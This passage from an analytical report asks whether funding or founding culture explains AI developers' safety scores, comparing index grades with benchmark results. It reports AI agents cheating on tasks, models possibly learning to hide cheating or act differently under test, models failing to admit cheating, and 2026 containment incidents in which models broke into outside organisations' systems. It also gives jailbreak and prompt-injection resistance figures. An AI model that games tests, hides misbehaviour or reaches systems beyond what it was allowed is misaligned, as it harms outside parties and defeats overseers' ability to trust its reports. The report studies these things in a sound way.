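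The Future of Life Institute similarly calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how the companies behaved commercially or what they wanted from lawmakers. This is a serious problem for scorecards, which give a lot of credit for stated commitments. The problem affects both groups, so it is a reason to distrust small differences in score but not to favour either group.

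### Are the raters too close to Anthropic?

Critics can also argue that Anthropic scores well because it belongs to the same intellectual community as its raters. Many people in that community believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they have developed similar ideas about what a careful company should do. A company whose founders share those ideas would find it easier to meet the criteria, even if its products were no safer than other companies' products.

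The design of the Index gives this argument some support. Companies can earn credit for endorsing the Institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Index also rewards support for AI safety laws. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. These are reasonable things for experts in the field to do, but a panel that doubted the risks would probably have graded Anthropic differently.

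The Institute also has financial links to people involved in the companies it rates. It is a nonprofit that depends on donations. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, years before he founded xAI, but xAI has not received a good grade. The more awkward link is through Jaan Tallinn, one of the Institute's co-founders, who led the first large funding round in 2021 for Anthropic, the company that has come first every time.

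The Institute's main protection is that outside reviewers assign the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". Screening for conflicts of interest can exclude someone who owns Anthropic shares, but shared beliefs can still influence the grades.

The best reply to the charge is that the reviewers have been hard on Anthropic. One wrote that its retreat from its earlier promises had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself and risked permanently losing control of it. The panel also criticised Anthropic's military work. One reviewer argued at length against relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which is a major part of Anthropic's safety research. The Institute's own statement on superintelligence also did little to help Anthropic.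 Six Anthropic employees signed it, but none of the company's leaders did. Among the rated companies, only Z.ai's chief executive signed.

This shows that the reviewers are not simply promoting Anthropic. It does not fully answer the charge, because people who share a company's outlook can criticise it severely and still prefer it to its competitors. Anthropic's benchmark results are a better answer, since a reviewer's opinion of the company cannot change how its models perform on a test. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic consistently scored highest on the safety benchmarks in the Winter 2025 Index, some of which come from researchers at Stanford. However, the Institute chose which benchmarks to include, and one reviewer warned that such tests are narrow and that companies sometimes game them.

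## Do better-rated developers have safer models and fewer incidents?

Scorecard ratings are a fairly good guide to how models from the best-rated and worst-rated developers behave. Anthropic usually comes first in the scorecards and does well on most independent tests of its models, while xAI does badly on both. The ratings are a poorer guide to models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They do not predict incidents, since in 2026 each of the top-rated developers had at least one incident in which a model got outside the limits of its test environment.

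### What Gray Swan's tracker measures

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of how AI models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan, a security company that two Carnegie Mellon professors founded in 2023, launched it on December 1, 2026. The benchmarks cover nine risk areas. Four are catastrophic: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five are security, data protection, harmful content, bias and how models treat users. iAfrica, relaying a TechCrunch report, also mentions tests for "dark patterns", tricks that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make.

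The tracker is a useful check on scorecards that rely on published documents, because developers cannot raise their tracker scores by publishing more. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker's newest model reports are from November, about five months after the Summer 2026 Index stopped collecting evidence, so we can use them to test whether the Index's grades predicted later scores.

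One benchmark measures how often AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Models from these two companies took the first seven places. At the other end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

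These results mostly match the Index, except for Google's. Google DeepMind scored about three times as high as xAI in the Index, yet its Flash model cheated more often than Grok. Other Google models cheated much less on the same benchmark, with rates of 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. If Neon represents Google, the four developers rank as they do in the Index except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Using Flash instead lowers the correlation to 0.6. With only four developers, a random order would reach 0.8 or higher one time in six.

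### Google leads on hidden instructions

The ranking changes on another Gray Swan benchmark, which measures resistance to prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page, email or file that it will read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese independent lab Moonshot.

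Big Tech divisions therefore had both the best and the worst result on this benchmark. On cheating, independent labs had the best results, but models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, along with NVIDIA's. Publishing model weights seems to matter more than who owns the developer. NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot all publish their weights, and Gray Swan found that models with published weights were generally easier to manipulate.

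Google's lead is recent. In November 2025, Gray Swan's attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That figure is not comparable with the new ones because attackers had up to 100 attempts, but Google still went from well behind Anthropic to slightly ahead of it in about a year. Over roughly the same period, Google's score in the Index fell by 0.07 points.

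### Gray Swan's customers

Gray Swan earns money from the companies it tests. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among its customers. It also notes that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. When announcing in May 2026 that it had raised $40 million, Gray Swan (2026) advertised that 11 recent model safety documents cite its work. Gray Swan also developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with NVIDIA.

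Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, and the results show no general bias towards its customers or partners. NVIDIA's model did worst on hidden instructions, and xAI and Google had some of the worst results on cheating. OpenAI's link to Gray Swan raises more concern about bias because OpenAI had the best result on cheating. Developers who pay Gray Swan to attack their models before release can also learn what its attacks look like, so their models may do better on its tests than they would against an unfamiliar attacker.

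### Other tests of cheating

*CheatBench* (2026), a second measurement from a different organisation, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests whether agents take a shortcut left in each task. The tasks cover ten categories, including mathematics, programming and office work. In September, OpenAI's Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 48.2%, and xAI's Grok 4.6 the highest, at 81.5%, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026).

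By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had taken first place with 11%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second with 39%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Gemini and DeepSeek 75% each and Grok 78%. Meta's result is surprising because the Index rates Meta well below OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A single figure per model doesn't show how much cheating varies by task. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cheated 5% of the time on some game tasks but 100% of the time on the tasks that involved writing reports or answering complex questions. A developer's place in the ranking could therefore depend on which tasks the testers chose. The researchers also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the particular opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

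*CheatBench* also has a possible conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, advises xAI for $1 a year (Observer, *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I*, 2025). If this affected the results, it did not help xAI.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found much lower rates when it tested five models on hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 7.8% and 9.1% for two Claude models and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three GPT models. The Claude models' lower rates are in line with the Index, but each model had only 475 runs, so the difference between 9.1% and 11.4% could easily be chance. The institute tested no model from a Big Tech division.

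More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests. The institute thinks how a company trains its models strongly influences cheating. If so, cheating rates reflect something the developer controls, and it makes sense to compare them with ratings of how careful the developer is.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested whether models' safeguards stop them from helping with chemical, biological and other weapons or with cyberattacks. It searched for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

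Two of the models were much harder to jailbreak than the other two, according to the results that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced in July. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

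This is the same order as in the Index, apart from the tie for first place. But we can't conclude much about the two groups from four models made by three independent labs and one Big Tech division. Independent labs would look far safer without Grok, but Google would look safer if Grok were the only independent model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also older than the other models. It was already available in March 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI introduced theirs in June. FAR.AI compared the companies' flagship models, which suits someone choosing between them in July but is a less fair test of Google's current ability to protect a model. In Gray Swan's later tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a low success rate against both Google's and OpenAI's models, but Google was still behind, with 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon compared with 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

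Claude Fable 5's safeguards had also failed publicly a few weeks earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* explains that the US government restricted the model on June 12, three days after its release, reportedly because Amazon had found a way to make it search for security flaws. Anthropic withdrew the model, improved its defenses against such attempts and restored it on July 1. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 may therefore reflect a safeguard that Anthropic had repaired under government pressure. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that withstanding its tests does not guarantee security.

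### Where the tests agree with the ratings

The technology company Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI against single-message attacks and attacks spread over a longer conversation. The models ranked differently on the two kinds of attack, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Amazon's Nova Micro failed against 64.9% of the single-message attacks and 30.9% of the conversations, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed against 18.1% and 73.3%. Amazon's model therefore did much worse than Google's on the first measure and much better on the second, although SaferAI's ratings put the two companies' safety frameworks only two percentage points apart.

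The next table compares the four developers that appear most often in these tests. The figures come from models of different ages, and lower is better in every row.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, cheating | 4.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% to 62.8% | 50.9% |
| *CheatBench*, September or October | 11% | 48.2% | 75% | 78% |
| Cisco, single message | 3.6% | 2.7% | 18.1% | 34.1% |
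| Cisco, conversation | 16.2% | 24.7% | 73.3% | 88.3% |
| FAR.AI, universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 0 | 249 | 448 |
| Gray Swan, hidden instructions | Close behind Google | – | 2.3% | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI do better than Google and xAI in all of the first five rows, as expected from their Index ratings. This is evidence that the ratings measure more than good paperwork. It doesn't support either version of the funding-model hypothesis, because xAI is an independent lab and usually comes last.

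Even xAI's results depend on which version of a model the testers use. Cisco's 88.3% figure is for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. With reasoning turned on, the figure was 43.5%, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 73.3%.

### OpenAI's results changed faster than its rating

OpenAI has scored between 2.10 and 2.31 in the last three editions of the Index, but its models' behaviour has been much less steady. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. The cheating prevented METR from measuring the model's ability reliably. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) explains that METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and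 more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

About five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of runs on Gray Swan's benchmark. METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, which may explain part of the drop. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also warns that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by learning to cheat more cleverly. A very low measured rate may therefore mean that the developer has trained its model not to cheat, or that the model has become harder to catch.

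Google's and Meta's test results also do not match their ratings. Google leads on hidden instructions but does badly on *CheatBench*, where Meta does much better than its rating would suggest.

### The 2026 containment incidents

Developers use restricted computer environments to test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A containment incident happens when a model reaches systems outside its test environment. The best-known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol worked with a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

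Anthropic reported its own incidents soon afterwards. It had reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to Singh, in *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it beat Anthropic*, Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that ran the tests. Claude was told it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but the test systems were online, and Claude treated the real companies as part of the exercise.

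Meta and Google also had cases, so all four developers at the top of the Index, two from each group, had at least one containment incident in 2026. If you judged developers only by whether they had an incident, the best-rated ones would look the most dangerous.

OpenAI's models broke into one organisation and Anthropic's into three, but these counts are a poor measure of whose record is worse. Anthropic says its models did not know that the targets were real. OpenAI's models were trying to get a better score by cheating, which suggests a more serious problem with how they behave. Anthropic's explanation does not excuse the company, which was responsible for checking that its contractor's test environment was secure.

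### Why incident counts mislead

Developers with the most capable models have more opportunities for this kind of incident, because a model that is bad at hacking cannot break into another company even if it tries. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and how often models tried to cheat, but capability does affect whether they succeed. One model in its study tried to reach the institute's own systems after failing at a task that a set-up error had made impossible. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the attempt set off an alarm and could have worked against weaker security.

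Companies that test more also find more incidents. Anthropic's models broke out in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Suppose another developer's models broke out at ten times that rate, but it ran only 1,000 such tests. It would expect 0.4 breakouts and, if the runs were independent, would have about a 65% chance of seeing none, which would make its record look cleaner than Anthropic's.

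Shared contractors also complicate incident counts. If several developers use the same testing company, one mistake in its set-up can cause incidents at all of them. These would look like separate failures by each developer, even though much of the fault lay with the testing company.

A developer also has to notice an incident and be willing to report it. Anthropic found its cases by going back through its test records, and a company that never looked would have nothing to disclose. A company couldn't rely on asking its models either, because those in the British study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports of their models' misbehaviour "good things", even though he thinks they reveal deep problems. Unless the law requires every developer to report incidents, a count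 of known incidents will partly measure honesty and make the more honest companies look worse.

Past incidents can also be a poor guide to a company's current models. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models twice in three months, then resumed in October with stronger protections and the models cut off from the internet. In November it reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, overstepped its limits in less than 1% of trials in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, down from about 5% for the previous version. Those are OpenAI's own figures, and according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, the company still worries that a model could recognise a test and behave differently.

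## Could founding culture or another difference explain the scores?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in all four editions of the AI Safety Index, despite their different funding. They share a founding culture, meaning the aims and beliefs about AI risk that founders bring to a company. All three were started by people who thought advanced AI could be very dangerous. Sorting developers by founding culture fits the Summer 2026 scores far better than sorting them by funding. However, the three also share other traits, including very capable models and long records of published research, and nine companies are too few to separate their effects from those of founding culture.

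### How founders' aims can outlast a change of owner

Researchers who study organisations call this kind of persistence imprinting. The idea goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who observed in 1965 that organisations founded in the same period often still resemble each other decades later. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more fully as a process in which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period, such as its founding, and keeps them even when its surroundings change a great deal.

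In *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, Marquis applies the idea to American banks, arguing that those founded in conditions that encouraged their units to work together should be more likely, much later, to grow by buying other banks. But according to *Historicizing Imprinting*, founding traits survive growth and new management only in some cases. In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips studied a social venture whose founders left early, and traced the imprint's later development to what the remaining members did with it. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, notes that researchers still know little about how founders leave their mark.

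Hiring is plausibly one way that founding culture affects an AI company's safety practice. Founders who worry about AI risk hire researchers who share the worry, and those researchers choose what to study and whom to hire next. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that many DeepMind employees felt closer to its co-founder Demis Hassabis and his mission than to Google. Their loyalty gave Hassabis some power over Google, DeepMind's only shareholder, because Google did not want to lose them to a competitor.

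The AI companies are a poor test of imprinting, however, because most of the founders have stayed. Hassabis still runs Google DeepMind, Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Their companies' scores could reflect what these men want now rather than their founding cultures. Meta's recent history suggests that current leadership matters. Yann LeCun, who set up its AI research lab in 2013 and has often dismissed fears of human extinction, has left the company, and the Index's reviewers noticed a more serious attitude to advanced risks after the change of leadership.

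### How the developers began

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at any intellectual task. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders obtained unusual terms. According to Hodson's source, both companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that gave an ethics board control of any future AGI. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. Hassabis also got Google to promise never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, as Perrigo (2025) recounts in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

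OpenAI began in 2015, partly because that sale had inspired Elon Musk and Altman to join forces, as Hassabis discussed with Fortune. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, had alarmed Musk by thinking it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, according to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

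A group of OpenAI employees led by Dario and Daniela Amodei left to found Anthropic in 2021. They wanted to build large models in a company that put more weight on safety. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei said his disagreement with OpenAI's leaders was about how to build powerful AI carefully and whether he could trust them to do it. He denied the common story that the group left because OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money, which would make funding the cause of the split.

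Other developers started with different priorities. LeCun's lab at Facebook, now Meta, emphasized open research. Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023 to build open models in Europe, and its leaders have consistently played down extreme risks. Alibaba's models came from its cloud business, Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and a hedge-fund manager founded DeepSeek. None of those three made AI risk a prominent reason for its existence.

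Musk doesn't fit neatly into the founding-culture explanation. He had long feared AI, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. He announced xAI that July. He said its purpose was to understand the universe, and argued that a very curious AI would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

These nine histories overlap too much to count as independent cases, especially those of the three leaders. Musk helped found OpenAI after attending a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Mistral did not take on the leaders' concerns even though one of its founders came from Google DeepMind, so working at one of these companies is not enough to pass on those concerns.

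### Founding culture predicts the scores better than funding

The next table groups the nine developers by founding culture and funding, and shows their Summer 2026 scores. It puts xAI with the companies that were not founded with safety in mind, though this is debatable.

| Founding culture | Independent labs | Big Tech divisions | Average of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 (average 2.47) | Google DeepMind 2.01 | 2.32 |
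| Other | Z.ai 0.88, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47, Mistral 0.33 (average 0.58) | Meta 1.32, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 (average 1.10) | 0.75 |
| **Average of the column** | 1.21 | 1.40 | |

Scores differ by 1.56 points between the two kinds of founding culture, about eight times the 0.19-point difference between the funding groups. Founding culture accounts for about 85% of the variance in scores, and funding for about 1%.

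Funding also seems to have opposite effects in the two rows. Independent labs are ahead by 0.46 points among companies with safety-minded founders, while Big Tech is ahead by 0.51 among the others. With only one company in the top right cell and two in the bottom right, there is too little data to conclude that independence helps founders who care about safety and that a corporate parent restrains those who do not.

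Google DeepMind is the most informative company in the table because it is funded like Meta's AI division, as part of an advertising business, but has a founding culture more like OpenAI's. It scored 0.27 points below OpenAI and 0.69 above Meta, which favours founding culture over funding as the explanation.

By contrast, SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks suggest that Google DeepMind's written commitments resemble those of an ordinary Big Tech division. It scored about the same as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and far below OpenAI.

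The two results are compatible if Hassabis and his colleagues still decide what Google DeepMind studies and tests, while executives at Google decide what the company commits to. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw a similar divide between the concerns Hassabis expresses in public and the conduct of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They also could not tell which body inside the company could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

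### Problems with the culture explanation

The most obvious weakness is that anyone sorting the companies today already knows their scores. The safety-minded group is exactly the top three of the nine companies. If the nine scores were evenly spaced, any label that picked out the top three would account for 68% of the variance, even if the label meant nothing. The actual figure is 85%, which is higher but much less impressive when compared with 68%.

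Earlier editions offer a partial check on whether labels applied in December 2024 would have predicted later scores. The gap between the groups was 0.83 points in that edition, and 1.35, 1.28 and 1.56 in the next three. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, none of which had a safety-minded founding, joined the Index during that time, and each entered at least a point below the lowest of the three leaders. Their scores clearly support the label, but the evidence would be more convincing if the newcomers had not also been less capable developers based outside the United States.

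xAI does more damage. If what matters is whether a founder feared AI before starting the company, xAI belongs in the safety-minded group. That group's average then falls to 1.90, the other rises to 0.77, and the gap shrinks from 1.56 to 1.13. Culture's share of the variance drops from 85% to 49%. Google DeepMind would also overtake the average of the safety-minded independent labs, so Big Tech would be ahead in both rows of the table.

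Someone who thinks founding culture explains the scores could reply that Musk's fears about AI never shaped xAI. The Index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and they noticed a gap between what Musk says about AI risk and what his company says and does. The reply may be right, but it redefines founding culture to mean only the beliefs a company acts on. Whether a company acts on its beliefs is very close to what the Index already grades, so it cannot explain the grades.

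The Index provides little evidence on whether founding culture explains the scores. The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on practices companies can document may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. None of the ratings includes an employee survey on, for example, how seriously managers take safety objections. The labels in the table are based on what founders said and the terms they negotiated.

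Some of those terms also did not last. Three years after Google promised DeepMind an ethics board, the Guardian published *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* In 2021 The Verge relayed a report that a different board, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work. Google removed its ban on military uses of AI in early 2025. "Our values and our intent has not changed," Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He told Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous and that democracies could no longer take their success for granted.

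OpenAI has dropped its founding promises too. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that a 2024 revision cut the statement to a single sentence that does not mention safety. By April 2026, OpenAI had also dropped its promise to step aside for a safer project (Euronews, 2026). Yet its Index score rose by almost a point between the first edition and the latest. Either its founding culture survived in its staff and research after the promises were dropped, or something other than culture was raising the score.

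### Capability and country

Developers with more capable models have stronger reasons to test them. A company learns little from an expensive trial of whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon if the model is too weak to do so. Successful developers also have more revenue to pay for safety researchers and get more attention from governments.

The five developers that Stelling and colleagues treat as capability leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) average 1.78 in the Summer 2026 Index. The other four average 0.64, a gap of 1.15 before rounding. DeepSeek did not have a model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for that edition, but the Institute kept it in for one more round because of its continued investment.

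Capability cannot be the whole explanation, because xAI and Meta score well below the other three. Among the capability leaders alone, the companies with safety-minded founders score 1.33 points higher. Anthropic was also the first to publish a safety framework. It did so in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available, so at least in that case, attention to safety came before leadership in capability.

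The five capability leaders are also the five developers with American owners. The gap between their scores and those of the other developers could therefore come from American law, American investors, the English-language research community or the models, and these scores cannot show which.

The domain grades are better evidence that country matters, because Chinese companies seem to do better on the subjects their regulators care about. Chinese law requires security assessments before a public launch and labels on AI-generated content, and serious violations can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover. But no binding national rule explicitly covers the extreme risks of frontier models or specifies how to assess them. All three Chinese developers received an F for Risk Assessment, while Z.ai and Alibaba received a C- for Current Harms, higher than Meta's D-.

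Strict law alone does not produce a high score. Mistral operates under the EU AI Act, the most ambitious AI law in the three regions, yet came last. One company from each region received a failing overall grade, so the Future of Life Institute concluded that poor safety is a global problem, not a regional one.

### Open weights, customers and safety teams

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of their main models, and Meta became known for doing so with its Llama series. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI keep the weights of their best models private.

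| How to divide the nine developers | Higher group | Lower group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 1.40 (3 Big Tech divisions) | 1.21 (6 independent labs) | 0.19 |
| Founding culture | 2.32 (3 safety-minded) | 0.75 (6 others) | 1.56 |
| Founding culture, with xAI as safety-minded | 1.90 (4) | 0.77 (5) | 1.13 |
| Closed or open weights | 1.90 (4 closed) | 0.77 (5 open) | 1.13 |
| Capability | 1.78 (5 leaders) | 0.64 (4 others) | 1.15 |
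| Country of owner | 1.78 (5 American) | 0.64 (4 others) | 1.15 |

Dividing the developers by whether they release open weights gives the same two groups as dividing them by whether a founder professed a fear of AI. This is probably not a coincidence, since people who think a model could be dangerous have a reason not to release its weights. LeCun and Mistral's founders defended open release partly because they thought the dangers were exaggerated. Open weights may therefore be one effect of founding culture, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a rival explanation.

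The Index's direct penalty for open weights is small. One of its nine Current Harms indicators measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model. If a reviewer weights all nine equally, this indicator can change the overall score by at most 4.3 ÷ 54, or about 0.08 points. Most of the 1.13-point gap must have other causes.

Whether a company sells to businesses or consumers is a less promising explanation. Companies that sell to businesses disclosed more in the Transparency Index, and one might expect business customers to demand safer products too. But Anthropic and Mistral, which both sell mainly to businesses, came first and last in the AI Safety Index, and OpenAI, which has the best-known consumer chatbot, came second.

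Consumer products expose a company to certain harms. Reviewers cited lawsuits that link OpenAI's and Google's products to suicides, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Anthropic got a B- for Current Harms, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. That 0.7-point difference in one domain changes the overall score by about 0.12 points, which is a modest part of Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind.

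Competition for consumers may also have weakened founders' caution. According to the *Book review*, Mallaby concludes that companies lost their reasons for releasing models gradually once ChatGPT became popular. OpenAI had released it hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". By then his competitors were behaving differently, though his beliefs about AI risk had presumably not changed much.

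Safety team size is the hardest of these differences to measure. Companies disagree about which jobs count as safety work, and four of the nine did not answer the Index's survey, which has questions about teams. Still, reviewers slightly raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades for safety frameworks because both companies have dedicated safety teams, even though neither has published a framework.

A large team is also partly a result of the other differences, because founders have to want one and someone has to pay for it. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, while earning £54 million from work for other Alphabet companies. Hodson calls the loss a pittance for Alphabet, although researchers were privately wondering whether Alphabet's chief financial officer would cut DeepMind's budget. The research record that now earns Google DeepMind credit in the Index is therefore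 partly due to its founders' interests and partly to Google's willingness to fund its losses. This is some of the better evidence for the pro-Big Tech version of the hypothesis, and a comparison that credits everything to founding culture would miss it.

### Could funding work through culture?

Comparing only companies with similar founders may isolate the effect of funding, depending on whether the founding culture or the funding model came first.

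If founders' beliefs determine how they fund their company, culture is a confounder that affects both funding and safety, and it makes sense to compare companies with similar cultures. There is some evidence that founders' beliefs do influence funding. Hassabis did not need to sell DeepMind, since it had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. He chose Google even though Meta had offered more. OpenAI's founders limited investors' profits so that the company would have less reason to release something catastrophically dangerous, as it explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

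But funding can also determine which beliefs survive. Founders who need enormous computing power may have to sell their company, and the new owner may then ignore the terms of the sale. Perrigo points out that only a few technology giants have the computers needed for AGI, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit. If funding affects safety partly by changing culture, comparing companies with the same culture would remove that part of the effect.

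A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a safety-minded culture adds 1.5 points to a company's score and survives in 60% of independent labs but 20% of Big Tech divisions. Independent funding would then raise the average score by 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6 points. Someone who compared only companies where the culture had survived would find no difference and wrongly conclude that funding did not matter.

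Among the nine companies in the Index, two of the six independent labs and one of the three Big Tech divisions had safety-minded founders. The share is a third in both groups, so founding culture does not explain the 0.19 gap in their scores. Counting xAI's founders as safety-minded would raise the independent labs' share to a half, which would give them a small advantage in founding culture.

These shares describe how companies began, whereas any effect of funding would mostly come later. They also leave out every founder who never reached the frontier. A founder who cared a great deal about safety and turned down both impatient investors and a corporate buyer would probably have run out of money for computing power, and so would not appear in any scorecard.

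Military contracts give the clearest sign of funding weakening a company's culture. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, so independence did not prevent the change. Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. At Google, the researcher Alex Turner spent months trying to stop a military deal that lacked limits on those uses. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he asked senior people known for their concern about AI safety to act, and nearly all declined. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, reports that Google signed the deal anyway and calls the outcome "a cautionary tale" about the conditions on which Hassabis had sold DeepMind.

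This contrast supports the argument for independent labs, since both companies had safety-minded founders and only the independent one held out. But it is only one pair of decisions. Anthropic's founders also control most of the votes in their company, which is rare among independent labs, so the contrast may show the value of founders' control more than the value of outside investors' money.

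## What happened to the scores when a developer's funding changed?

Three developers in the AI Safety Index changed their ownership or financial structure between October 2025 and February 2026, and only xAI clearly did worse than its peers afterwards. Its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65 after SpaceX bought the company. Z.ai lost points after listing its shares, but the two Chinese developers whose funding stayed the same also lost points. OpenAI's restructuring had no visible effect on its score. Developers with and without funding changes also weakened their promises to pause development, which suggests a shared pressure.

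### Why follow one developer over time?

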